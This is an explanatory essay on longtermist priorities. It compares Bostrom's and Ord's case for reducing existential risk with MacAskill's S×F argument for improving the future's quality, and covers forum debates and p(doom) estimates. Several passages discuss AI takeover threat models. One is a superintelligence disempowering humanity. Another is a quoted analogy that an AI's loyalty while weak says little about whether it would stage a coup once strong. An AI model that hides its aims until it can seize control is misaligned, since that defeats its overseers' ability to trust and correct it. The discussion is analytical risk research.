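# Why some thinkers rank preventing AI catastrophe above improving the future that follows

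## The two priorities and the model used to compare them

Longtermism is the view that today's most important decisions matter chiefly through their effect on the distant future. People who hold it disagree about what to work on first. Some would first try to prevent catastrophes from which humanity could never recover, and they usually rank advanced AI as the top risk. Others think that even if humanity avoids every such catastrophe, it will probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could have, and that this shortfall deserves comparable effort.

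In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. His rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, another philosopher, published a book on these risks in 2020. AI-safety researchers often reach the same priority from a more immediate worry. In *The Problem* (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, predict an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade.

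The main challenge comes from the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought. In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argued that more value is at stake in the quality of the future than in whether humanity has one. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays, and Phil Trammell co-wrote the technical supplement. In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode from October, MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss the challenges beyond AI takeover.

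### What counts as surviving

Both camps use the term existential catastrophe to mean more than extinction. Bostrom's definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential, such as a civilisation stagnating for ever or reaching technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also includes unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. The exact definition is still debated, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed several rival versions, some based on lost potential and some on lost expected value.

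The wider meaning matters a great deal for AI. If a superintelligent system with worthless goals took permanent control but kept some humans alive, humans would not be extinct, yet nearly all the value of the future would be lost. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought paper, compares keeping humans alive in this way to how people conserve giant pandas.

MacAskill uses "Surviving" in this sense. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he counts disempowerment by a valueless superintelligence as a failure to survive, even if it leaves people alive. He therefore counts most AI-safety work as survival work, including research meant to stop AI systems from seizing control. Anyone who takes "survival" to mean only that people go on living will misread the dispute. MacAskill has remarked that people easily confuse existential risk with extinction risk.

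In the supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Trammell count a future as near-worthless, and so not as survival, if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100%. They chose a band because many moral views would give a world under misaligned AI some tiny value. With a cut-off at exactly zero, almost all current longtermist work, including AI safety, would arguably have counted as work on flourishing.

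They admit that the band awkwardly counts an AI takeover or a human coup as survival with a poor result if it leaves a future worth 3% of the best feasible one. Their division also puts futures with astronomical amounts of suffering on the flourishing side. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but decided that line was too blurry.

### How the model works

MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Extinction has a value of zero, and a "best feasible future" has a value of 100%. That future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so a better outcome could in principle exceed 100%.

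Moorhouse and MacAskill define the percentages in between using gambles. A future is worth 10% if having it for certain is exactly as good as a lottery with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. So if a guaranteed world of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people is worth less than 10%, the lottery is better. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of their argument, they grant that intuition strongly favours the guarantee, but argue that intuition is wrong here.

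With the scale in place, the derivation sets aside everything before 2100, since a longtermist expects almost all value to lie later. The expected value (EV) of the long-run future then splits according to whether an existential catastrophe happens this century:

EV = P(survival) × EV(given survival) + P(catastrophe) × EV(given catastrophe)

A future after an existential catastrophe is worth roughly zero by definition, so the second product can be ignored. The first product needs one more split, because a civilisation that survives this century may still suffer a catastrophe in a later one. It would then miss nearly all the value that a very long future could hold, and MacAskill and Trammell treat that case as worth roughly nothing too.

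Three factors remain: the chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving later centuries given that we survive this one, and the expected value of the future if we do both. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change the chance of surviving later centuries, and that it stays the same whichever action we choose. A constant multiplier cannot alter the ranking of options, so they divide it out:

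EV ≈ S × F

In the model, S, for Surviving, is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens this century. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that the assumption about later centuries is not strictly true. They think relaxing it would strengthen their case, partly because efforts to lower risk in later centuries would look more like work on flourishing than like work on this century's dangers. They also assume that F is positive. If the expected future were worse than extinction, raising the odds of survival would do harm, and the comparison would need a different starting point.

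### The 80% and 10% example

In his standard illustration, MacAskill sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which is close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible value.

Removing all risk of existential catastrophe, with everything else unchanged, would raise S to 100% and the product to 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Removing the whole shortfall in flourishing instead, from the same starting point, would raise F to 100% and the product to 80%, a gain of 72%. On these numbers, the flourishing problem is 36 times as large.

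In perhaps the most striking form of MacAskill's argument, a much smaller improvement in the futures where we survive (F) matches the whole benefit of eliminating the risk. If F rises from 10% to 12.5% while S stays at 80%, the product is 0.8 × 0.125, or 10%, the same as if survival were certain and F stayed at 10%.

In general, eliminating catastrophe risk gains F × (1 − S), and eliminating the shortfall in flourishing gains S × (1 − F). These expand to F − SF and S − SF. Both subtract the same term, SF, so the shortfall in flourishing is the larger problem exactly when S is greater than F.

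Small steps obey the same condition. One extra percentage point of F is worth S/F times as much as one extra point of S, which in the example means eight times. The ratio for solving each problem completely is steeper, because it equals the odds of surviving, S/(1 − S), divided by the corresponding figure for flourishing, F/(1 − F). That is 4 divided by 1/9, or 36. It grows very quickly as S approaches 100% and F approaches zero, as the range of estimates that MacAskill and Trammell consider makes plain:

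| S | F | Gain from removing all catastrophe risk | Gain from removing all shortfall in flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

Their own guess, allowing for uncertainty, is a ratio of around 100. But the ordering reverses for someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving and expects survivors to achieve half of what is feasible. That person should regard catastrophe as the larger problem by a factor of nine. MacAskill acknowledges that his argument fails for people with a very high "p(doom)", their probability of catastrophe. The threshold depends on F. If F is 10%, the probability of catastrophe has to exceed 90% before the ordering reverses. Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% for this century as fairly typical among people who had studied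 the question.

Multiplying a gain in S by F assumes that rescued worlds are as promising as the average surviving world. They may well be worse, since a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run in other ways. MacAskill and Trammell think this strengthens their case.

Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F then averages the familiar 10%, and the risk the familiar 20%. Now suppose we learn that our efforts averted a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. By Bayes' rule, the probability that we live in the badly run world is now 95%, and the expected value of F falls from 10% to 1.9%. Averting the catastrophe was therefore worth about a fifth of what the simple calculation suggests.

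No one knows how large this discount should be, since a milder contrast between the two worlds would shrink it. MacAskill and Trammell also describe a case that points the other way. If very efficient AI algorithms are possible, AI takeover is more likely, but a good future could also achieve more with the same computing power, so the worlds at greatest risk of takeover might be unusually valuable to save. They find this consideration weaker and call the matter debatable.

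### Why MacAskill and Moorhouse think flourishing is low

The case for a low F begins with the claim that a near-best future is a narrow target. A rich, free and contented society could still choose the wrong population size, treat digital minds as property, or promote the wrong kind of wellbeing, and any one of these mistakes might lose most of the achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by treating value as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so their product averages only about 0.03. This is a toy model, and whether value really multiplies in this way depends on one's moral view.

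People can hit narrow targets when they aim at them, as they did when they invented aircraft. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will converge on the right values and act on them, even with superintelligent advisers, because reflection may move people with different starting points further apart. They are more hopeful about trade. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill explains that environmentalists might keep the Earth while utilitarians spread joy through distant galaxies, though threats or a concentration of power could undermine such deals. These considerations have changed his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, as a share of what it might be. He once put it below 1%, then raised it to nearly 10%, and later settled on 5–10%.

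### From the size of a problem to its priority

The condition S > F can show which problem is bigger, but not where another researcher or another million dollars would do the most good. To judge that, MacAskill and Trammell use three factors common in the effective altruism movement: scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are already doing), and tractability (how far extra effort would help).

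They judge flourishing to be the larger and more neglected problem, but probably the less tractable one. Most people want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but hardly anyone worries about subtle moral errors thousands of years from now. That indifference could also make it hard to win support for preventing those errors. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view.

MacAskill's conclusion is therefore milder than the ratios in the table might suggest. He places work on flourishing "in the same ballpark of priority" as work on surviving, and says he is not confident that it ranks higher. He also notes that special obligations to people alive today generally favour preventing catastrophe. The 2026 paper rejects an exclusive focus on existential risk but affirms that reducing such risk remains important. MacAskill and Trammell recommend significant work on both problems,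 with personal fit often deciding which one a person should take up. They add that many people would give up too much by switching, and will still do the most good in existential risk reduction, which is the better-developed field.

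## Why catastrophe is said to come first: keeping options open

The case for putting catastrophe first is much older than the S × F model and began as an argument about speed. An advanced civilisation could spread through space and support enormous numbers of happy people, so with every year of delay, people who could have lived never do. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Counting only biological humans, he put it at more than ten trillion potential lives for each second of delay, or about 10²⁹ if computers can run human minds.

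Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants as much wellbeing as possible should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays we could realistically cause last years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long, raising the probability that we get it by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of it. He therefore claims that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years, and that for standard utilitarians, reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

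Bostrom's calculation shows that safety matters more than speed, but not that it matters more than the quality of the future, because he assumed only that future lives would be worth living and did not ask how much better some colonised futures might be than others.

### Why a later choice might be a better one

Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk contains a different argument, which relies less on counting lives. He wrote that we may well be confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able even to imagine the best outcomes. If so, preserving and ideally improving humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it has great option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. For example, someone choosing between two houses is better off waiting for the surveyor's report, provided that neither house sells in the meantime.

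The argument combines three claims, some more certain than others: nobody can reverse an existential catastrophe, we do not yet know which future is best, and later people, probably with help from AI, will choose better than we would.

An existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition, but smaller mistakes can be irreversible too. For example, a slightly unjust constitution that nobody could ever amend would also close off options.

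People on both sides of this debate agree that we don't know what the best future would be. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill advised against aiming at any specific utopia, because making today's best guesses permanent could preserve errors we can't yet see.

The claim about later people is the hardest to establish. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by one of MacAskill's colleagues at Forethought, argues from history that if people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that sixty years ago they would have taken segregation. It also suggests that AI could eventually do more reflection in a few years than humans could in a thousand. One reader objected that long chains of reasoning, including moral reasoning, go wrong unless people keep testing them against the world. Later people may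 also know what is right and still choose not to do it.

### Ord's three phases

In *The Precipice*, Ord turned these ideas into a strategy. Humanity should first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It should then take its time to work out which future would be best, a stage Ord calls the Long Reflection. It should try to achieve its potential only after that.

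Existential security requires more than surviving the present century. *What is existential security*, an essay that collects Ord's main passages on the subject, reproduces his calculations. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The essay adds that a constant risk would also suffice if it were small enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year, sustained for a trillion years, adds up to about 1%.

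Ord therefore wants people to fight the immediate dangers and build institutions that will manage later ones. In a 2020 interview, he compared humanity to an adolescent with enough power to get into serious trouble but little patience or foresight. If humanity's lifespan were scaled down to one human life, a government that looks two elections ahead would be planning for the next eight hours. He thought trying to slow technology was a poor use of effort, partly because other countries would get ahead of any that held back. He preferred to improve humanity's collective judgement.

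Better collective judgement would reduce the risk of catastrophe and help survivors choose a better future. Ord's first phase therefore includes some work that could raise F, and the two camps' practical recommendations are more alike than their slogans are.

*For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord has explained he did not mean the Long Reflection as an exact blueprint. The essay also acknowledges that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years to reflect. The more modest proposal is that people should think carefully before they make decisions that will bind everyone for billions of years.

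### A small example of when waiting pays

The value of waiting depends on what later people do, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are two accounts of what makes a future good, each with an even chance of being right. A future built on the right account is worth 1, and a future built on the wrong one is worth nothing. A generation that commits to one account now gets an expected value of 0.5. If it waits, its successors have a probability q of learning the right answer and a probability r of acting on it once they know, so waiting has an expected value of q × r.

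Suppose q is 0.9. If r is 0.8, waiting yields 0.72, which is clearly better than the 0.5 from committing now on a coin toss. If r is 0.4, waiting yields only 0.36, so tossing the coin today is better, even though the successors are just as likely to know the answer. The two policies are equally good when r is about 0.56. Letting successors who never learn the answer guess would add at most 0.05, which is too little to change either comparison.

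Ord puts security before reflection because a catastrophe during the wait would reduce the yield to zero. In the favourable case, where waiting is worth 0.72, it would be better to commit immediately if waiting added a risk of catastrophe above roughly 31%.

The example also shows that the popular claim that flourishing can wait holds only if r will be high without our help. It could be low if a ruler knows what is good but doesn't care, or if fierce competition leaves nobody free to act on what they know. Work to prevent such outcomes, perhaps by keeping power widely distributed, raises r, so it counts as work on flourishing in MacAskill's model.

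Writers who focus on preventing future suffering go further, arguing that option value is weakest in the futures that worry them most. Keeping options open achieves little unless thoughtful and compassionate people end up in control, because nobody else will use those options well. But if such people are in control, they will already have avoided most of the terrible futures. These writers still give option value some weight, since even wise successors may learn something that changes their priorities.

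### How Ord compares safety with other improvements

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord also compares risk reduction directly with other ways of changing the long-run future. He pictures history as a curve that shows how much value humanity produces at each moment. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, or average height multiplied by duration.

He calls a permanent proportional improvement an "enhancement". For example, making every future moment 1.25% better multiplies the value of the whole future by 1.0125. Raising the chance of surviving a near-term risk from 80% to 81% multiplies the future's expected value by 81/80, which is also 1.0125. On this model the two changes are worth the same. In other cases, the change with the larger factor is worth more, whether it prevents catastrophe or improves the future that follows.

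Ord nevertheless thinks risk reduction has an advantage. An improvement counts as an enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise. If campaigners end an injustice that would have ended fifty years later anyway, they gain fifty years of progress, which is a lot by ordinary standards but very little compared with a future of millions of years. The loss from an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, so preventing one meets this condition much more easily. Ord thinks the enhancements most likely to meet it are those made before some kind of lock-in, when values or institutions become effectively permanent.

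Simply speeding up progress does much worse. If humanity lasts a million years, bringing all progress forward by one year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival, which Ord considers far more achievable. Speeding up progress may even do harm if it also brings forward humanity's end. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord suggests that one response is to advance some kinds of progress relative to others, which would change the course of humanity's future rather than how soon it happens.

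MacAskill accepted the framework but drew a different lesson from it. In a comment on Ord's chapter, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, he wrote that humanity will plausibly either die out within the next thousand years or so or survive for billions, whereas the future's average value could fall anywhere between the best and the worst possible. He therefore argued that it makes sense to look only for drastic changes to the future's duration, but to consider smaller changes to its average value too.

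### The assumption that futures are all or nothing

MacAskill developed this objection with Guive Assadi in *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026). They argue that focusing only on existential risk depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under this assumption, possible futures cluster tightly around two values, one near zero and one very high, and nothing we do could produce a future outside those clusters. If that were true, the only way to help would be to make a future in the high cluster more likely.

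Bostrom himself made a similar point, writing that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously.

To make the disagreement precise, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action in two. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript 0 marks a baseline in which we waste our time or money, and 1 marks the action:

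Change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first product is the action's "existential impact", the gain from a lower risk of catastrophe. The second is its "trajectory impact", the gain from a better future if no catastrophe happens. Under Dichotomy, the second product is always tiny.

The main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently entrench some authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. Suppose the future without that government is worth 100 units if humanity survives. The existential impact is then (1 − 0.99) × 100, a gain of 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. Following Maxipok would still mean creating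 the government, even though expected value would fall from 99 to 95, or about 4%.

The verdict depends on the numbers, because a government that removed a 6% risk of extinction would be worth having despite its faults. The example also requires the 5% loss to be permanent, which is hard to know about any political institution.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026) summarised three defences of Dichotomy in *Against Maxipok*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, and explained why they reject each one.

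One defence, which Bostrom mentioned, is that many sufficiently good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track", or move ever closer to the best course of development. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep his existing preferences. They also consider the idea that very rich people run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest on doing good. But some selfish desires, such as the desire to live as long as possible, have no natural limit, and sincere idealists might use their galaxies to build endless temples to the wrong god.

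Another defence is that value has a fairly low upper limit, so almost any decent future would come close to the maximum. This fits the common-sense preference for a guaranteed happy world over a gamble on something better. MacAskill and Assadi object that badness probably has no matching limit. The range of possible futures would then have a long negative tail instead of two clusters, and preventing extinction might make the expected future worse.

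The remaining defence says that the best use of resources, nicknamed "valorium", may be vastly better than almost any other. Civilisation would then achieve nearly all possible value if it produced valorium, and almost none if it didn't. This idea has some support, since more than half of respondents in one survey rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But different groups may control different star systems. If one group devotes its tenth of the universe to valorium, the future has about a tenth of the maximum value, which is neither extreme. Moral uncertainty weakens the defence further, because a future that is superb on one theory and worthless on another has a middling expected value.

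The point about divided resources may be weaker than it looks. A commenter on the forum noted that if a great many groups share the universe, their differences will tend to average out. Most surviving futures would then be worth about the same, and the main task would be to avoid extinction before the universe is divided. MacAskill and Assadi's argument works best when only a few large groups exist and we can influence what they want.

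A defender of maxipok could also argue that the effects of everything except existential catastrophe fade with time. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi reply that several kinds of lock-in could happen within our lifetimes. Humanity might hand control to AI, settle the legal rights of digital minds or divide up the resources of space, and whoever benefits could use advanced AI to enforce the arrangement indefinitely. They suggest postponing such decisions (for instance, with a temporary ban on claiming territory in space) or writing major treaties so that governments must reauthorise them. Both measures keep options open, so they apply Bostrom's own reasoning to dangers short of catastrophe.

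### What defenders of Maxipok reply

Several commenters on the forum disagreed. One argued that Maxipok is a heuristic, so calling it false makes little sense. Bostrom himself called it "at best" a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb will sometimes be wrong, and critics should ask whether it is wrong more often than other rules people might realistically follow. The world-government case shows that exceptions exist, but not how to recognise them in practice or that people who looked for them would do better on average.

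This is a good defence of Maxipok as a guide for busy people. It gives less support to the stronger view that existential risk should be the *sole* priority, which the commenter did not defend.

The commenter also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that predictably lead us away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. These lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. Ord's trajectory chapter similarly treats about a tenth of the future's value as the most that could remain after an existential catastrophe.

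Some of this disagreement is about where to draw the line between catastrophe and flourishing. Suppose a bad lock-in reduces the future from 10% of the best feasible value to 1%. The commenter would call this a catastrophe, but MacAskill and Trammell would classify it as a flourishing problem because 1% is outside their near-zero band. The substantive question is how many lock-ins do moderate damage, like the 5% loss under the world government. The commenter offered an intuition about this but no evidence.

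Another commenter argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on a procedure for deciding. Anyone who tried to shape the long-run future without such agreement might have to impose a choice on everyone else. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an AI-safety research agenda, similarly concentrates on human extinction because of its "relative concreteness, and agreeability".

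That advantage applies mainly to preventing extinction. Existential catastrophe also includes permanent dystopia, and governments that agree about extinction may disagree bitterly about what counts as dystopia. Following maxipok can itself mean supporting something as contentious as a world government. But rivals with very different ideals could all accept a delay before anyone makes an irreversible decision, and MacAskill and Assadi favour several such delays.

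### Bostrom's 2026 paper on people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence could be worthwhile even at a very high risk of killing everyone, which might seem to abandon the case for caution. He compares developing it to dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

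In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then increases expected lifespan as long as (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the benefit, and would fall to about 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life.

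When Bostrom assumes in his model that safety research reduces the danger over time, a delay often becomes worthwhile, but usually one of less than ten years. If the delay is too long, many people now alive will die before they can benefit. For many settings of the model, he recommends moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

All of this follows from what Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Maxipok takes an impersonal perspective, which also counts future generations, and Bostrom leaves that analysis for later work. He does note that, from an impersonal perspective, even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk. The 2026 paper is therefore not a retraction, and Bostrom had drawn the same distinction in 2003. He wrote then that a utilitarian who cares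 about total wellbeing should always choose safety over speed, while one who cares only about existing people has to balance the two.

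## Replies to the claim that we are nearer to surviving than to flourishing

MacAskill's estimates favour work on flourishing over work on survival because he thinks humanity is closer to certain survival than to the best feasible future. When he announced the *Better Futures* essays on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2025, readers objected that he had underestimated the danger from AI, or that AI with the right goals would itself make the future go well. They also asked why he measured survival only up to 2100, and whether a world that narrowly escaped catastrophe would be a poor one.

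### How likely a catastrophe is

In the announcement, published with Forethought, MacAskill cited three estimates of the risk this century. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of extinction at about 4%. A group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, put it at 1%. Ord put the chance of any existential catastrophe at 16%.

Seth Herd, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that nobody who looks at the problem in detail can defend a figure below 10%. He claimed that people grow more pessimistic the longer they think about alignment, and that the forecasters MacAskill cited had spent far less time on it than specialists.

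A commenter called Arepo asked for evidence and suspected a selection effect, since people who reject the arguments for AI extinction have little reason to publicise their views. Herd admitted that he had no clean citation and that people who already find AI dangerous are more likely to enter the field, but he thought many of them would change their minds if the worry were mistaken. David Mathers, a superforecaster, was less sure they would. Many alignment researchers belong to the rationalist community, a movement devoted to better reasoning, and Mathers thought belief in high AI risk had become part of its identity. His own estimate of the risk had nevertheless moved towards theirs, but remained far below 50%.

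Surveys show that these groups disagree, but not why. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median audience member at a Harvard event chose the 40–60% range before the event. The median was 5% among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. This fits Herd's view that optimists often don't know the arguments, but it also fits Arepo's, because people who are already worried are the most likely to read about safety.

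The superforecasters' record may not help much either. Their 1% estimate comes from a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, so they finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As Michael Dickens notes in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, subject experts in the same tournament thought extinction about ten times as likely as the superforecasters did. The gap remained after each group tried to persuade the other.

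Will Aldred, who has worked full-time in forecasting, doubted that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, because nobody gets quick feedback on predictions about the next century. He quoted another forecaster's example of a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year. Such a disaster happens once every 50 years on average, and until it does, people who predicted 0% have the better record.

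More recent estimates still range widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) gives the Metaculus figure for March 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of a panel of AI experts from May and June 2026. At the high end, MIRI's research leaders expect extinction unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

| Who | Outcome | Probability |
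|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, from any cause | 5% (mean), with about 3 points from AI |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) |
| 59 leaders in existential-risk and AI-safety work, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% (median) |
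| MIRI's research leaders | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response | Over 90% |

None of these outcomes exactly matches MacAskill's definition of existential catastrophe. The expert panel's figure, for example, includes disasters from which humanity would recover, but leaves out an AI takeover that keeps everyone alive.

MacAskill has called the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high, for example 1–40%. On a podcast, he put his own estimate at 1–10%. MIRI's estimate is much higher because it believes that AI will go far beyond human ability and that nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals. Engineers usually make AI work by letting it fail and fixing the problem, but they might not get a second try with a superintelligence.

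A MIRI staff member compared gradual AI progress to giving a general one new soldier a day. His army grows slowly, but his loyalty while he is too weak for a coup is poor evidence of what he will do once he is strong enough to win one. MacAskill asked in reply how anyone could be so confident that today's safety work will not be enough, even with help from AI systems of roughly human ability.

MacAskill's answer to Herd did not depend on who was right about this. If F is 10%, flourishing is a larger problem than survival as long as the risk is below 90%. It is 27 times as large at the 25% risk that the median safety leader expects, and nine times as large at 50%.

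Even MIRI's estimate might not reverse the order, because it applies only if governments fail to act. Suppose governments have a 25% chance of acting, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving if they do and a 5% chance if they don't. Then S is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 24%, which is still more than 10%. But a higher risk shrinks MacAskill's ratio, and a small ratio matters less if flourishing is also harder to improve.

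Herd had taken MacAskill to mean that survival was nearly certain. Another commenter, Ben West, explained that MacAskill meant only that S was higher than F. Herd then accepted that people should "tilt a little toward futures with more flourishing", but he still had doubts about F.

### Whether aligned AI would bring a good future

Herd wrote that solving alignment would probably bring near-optimal flourishing, and that failing would kill everyone. In a later comment on Forethought's announcement, he called alignment the crux for both survival and flourishing. He thinks the first aligned systems will probably take orders from particular people. He argued that most people would want others to flourish, given enough time to think about it, and that very few are cruel enough to prevent it for ever.

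Dickens made the narrower claim that if humanity survives superintelligent AI, the AI can work out how to keep existential risk low from then on. He took surviving AI to mean both aligning it and governing it fairly, so that nobody can use it to set up a permanent dictatorship. Such a civilisation would be safe but might still fall well short of the best feasible future, so Dickens's claim supports a high F less directly than Herd's does.

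If Herd is right, the arithmetic changes completely. Suppose S is 50% and F is 90%, so the expected value of the future is 45% of the best feasible value. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 90%, a gain of 45 percentage points, while removing the whole shortfall in flourishing would raise it to 50%, a gain of only 5. Catastrophe is now the larger problem by a factor of nine. Changing S and F separately shows which of them does the work:

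| S | F | Gain from removing all catastrophe risk | Gain from removing all shortfall in flourishing | Larger problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | Flourishing, by 36 times |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 45% | Flourishing, by 9 times |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | Catastrophe, by 2.25 times |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 5% | Catastrophe, by 9 times |

MacAskill's ordering still holds if the risk is 50% instead of 20%, but it reverses if F is 90%, even at his own illustrative level of risk. The level of risk also matters, because someone who puts it at 5% should regard flourishing as the larger problem even if F is 90%. But for most people who worry about AI, the result depends more on what they expect after alignment than on how likely they think alignment is.

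MacAskill expects humanity to get the future badly wrong even if alignment goes well. He and Moorhouse argue that a rich and free society could lose most of the achievable value through a single moral mistake. Alignment in Herd's sense also leaves open whose orders AI will follow. Forethought's supplement therefore treats the choice of goals for AI as a separate problem. MacAskill and Trammell want goals that would lead a superintelligence to produce a good future if it escaped human control, and would help society avoid a disastrous lock-in if it did not.

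Fair government is not guaranteed either. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Authoritarian governments can fall, but superintelligence might arrive while one is in power.

To see how much confidence Herd's conclusion requires, suppose that fair government with aligned AI would achieve 90% of the best feasible value, and unfair government only 5%. F is then above 50% if the chance of fair government is more than about 53%, and above 80% if that chance is more than about 88%. So people who put the risk of catastrophe at 50% can prioritize preventing it with moderate confidence in fair government, but people who put the risk at 20% need to be very confident.

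All of this assumes that fair government would achieve 90%, which MacAskill and Moorhouse dispute. Herd was guessing what people would want after long reflection, and he called his guess "just one theory". MacAskill's low F also rests on philosophical argument and toy models, so neither of them has anything like a measurement.

### Whether surviving this century is enough

In the S × F model, S accounts only for catastrophes before 2100. The commenter JackM objected that longtermists need existential security, because a civilisation that survives this century and dies in the next still loses almost all of its future. Security is much harder to achieve than another 75 years of survival, so humanity may be far from the ceiling on survival.

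MacAskill replied that later risk reduces the value of both aims by the same proportion. Suppose humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving later centuries if it survives this one. In the 80% and 10% example, the expected value of the future falls from 8% to 0.8%. Removing this century's risk would then gain 0.2 percentage points, while removing the shortfall in flourishing would gain 7.2, still 36 times as much.

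This answers JackM's objection as a defence of preventing catastrophes this century. It also reveals a third problem, which is that the model treats *later* risk as fixed. In this example, removing all later risk would gain 7.2 percentage points, as much as perfecting flourishing. If later risk can be reduced, MacAskill expects the best methods to resemble work on flourishing, such as helping people make wiser decisions together.

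Arepo preferred settlements in space. If three settlements each have a 10% chance of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. Their fates may not be independent, though, because a hostile AI could spread from one settlement to the next. Still, settling space doesn't look much like moral improvement, so MacAskill can't count all work on later risk as work on flourishing.

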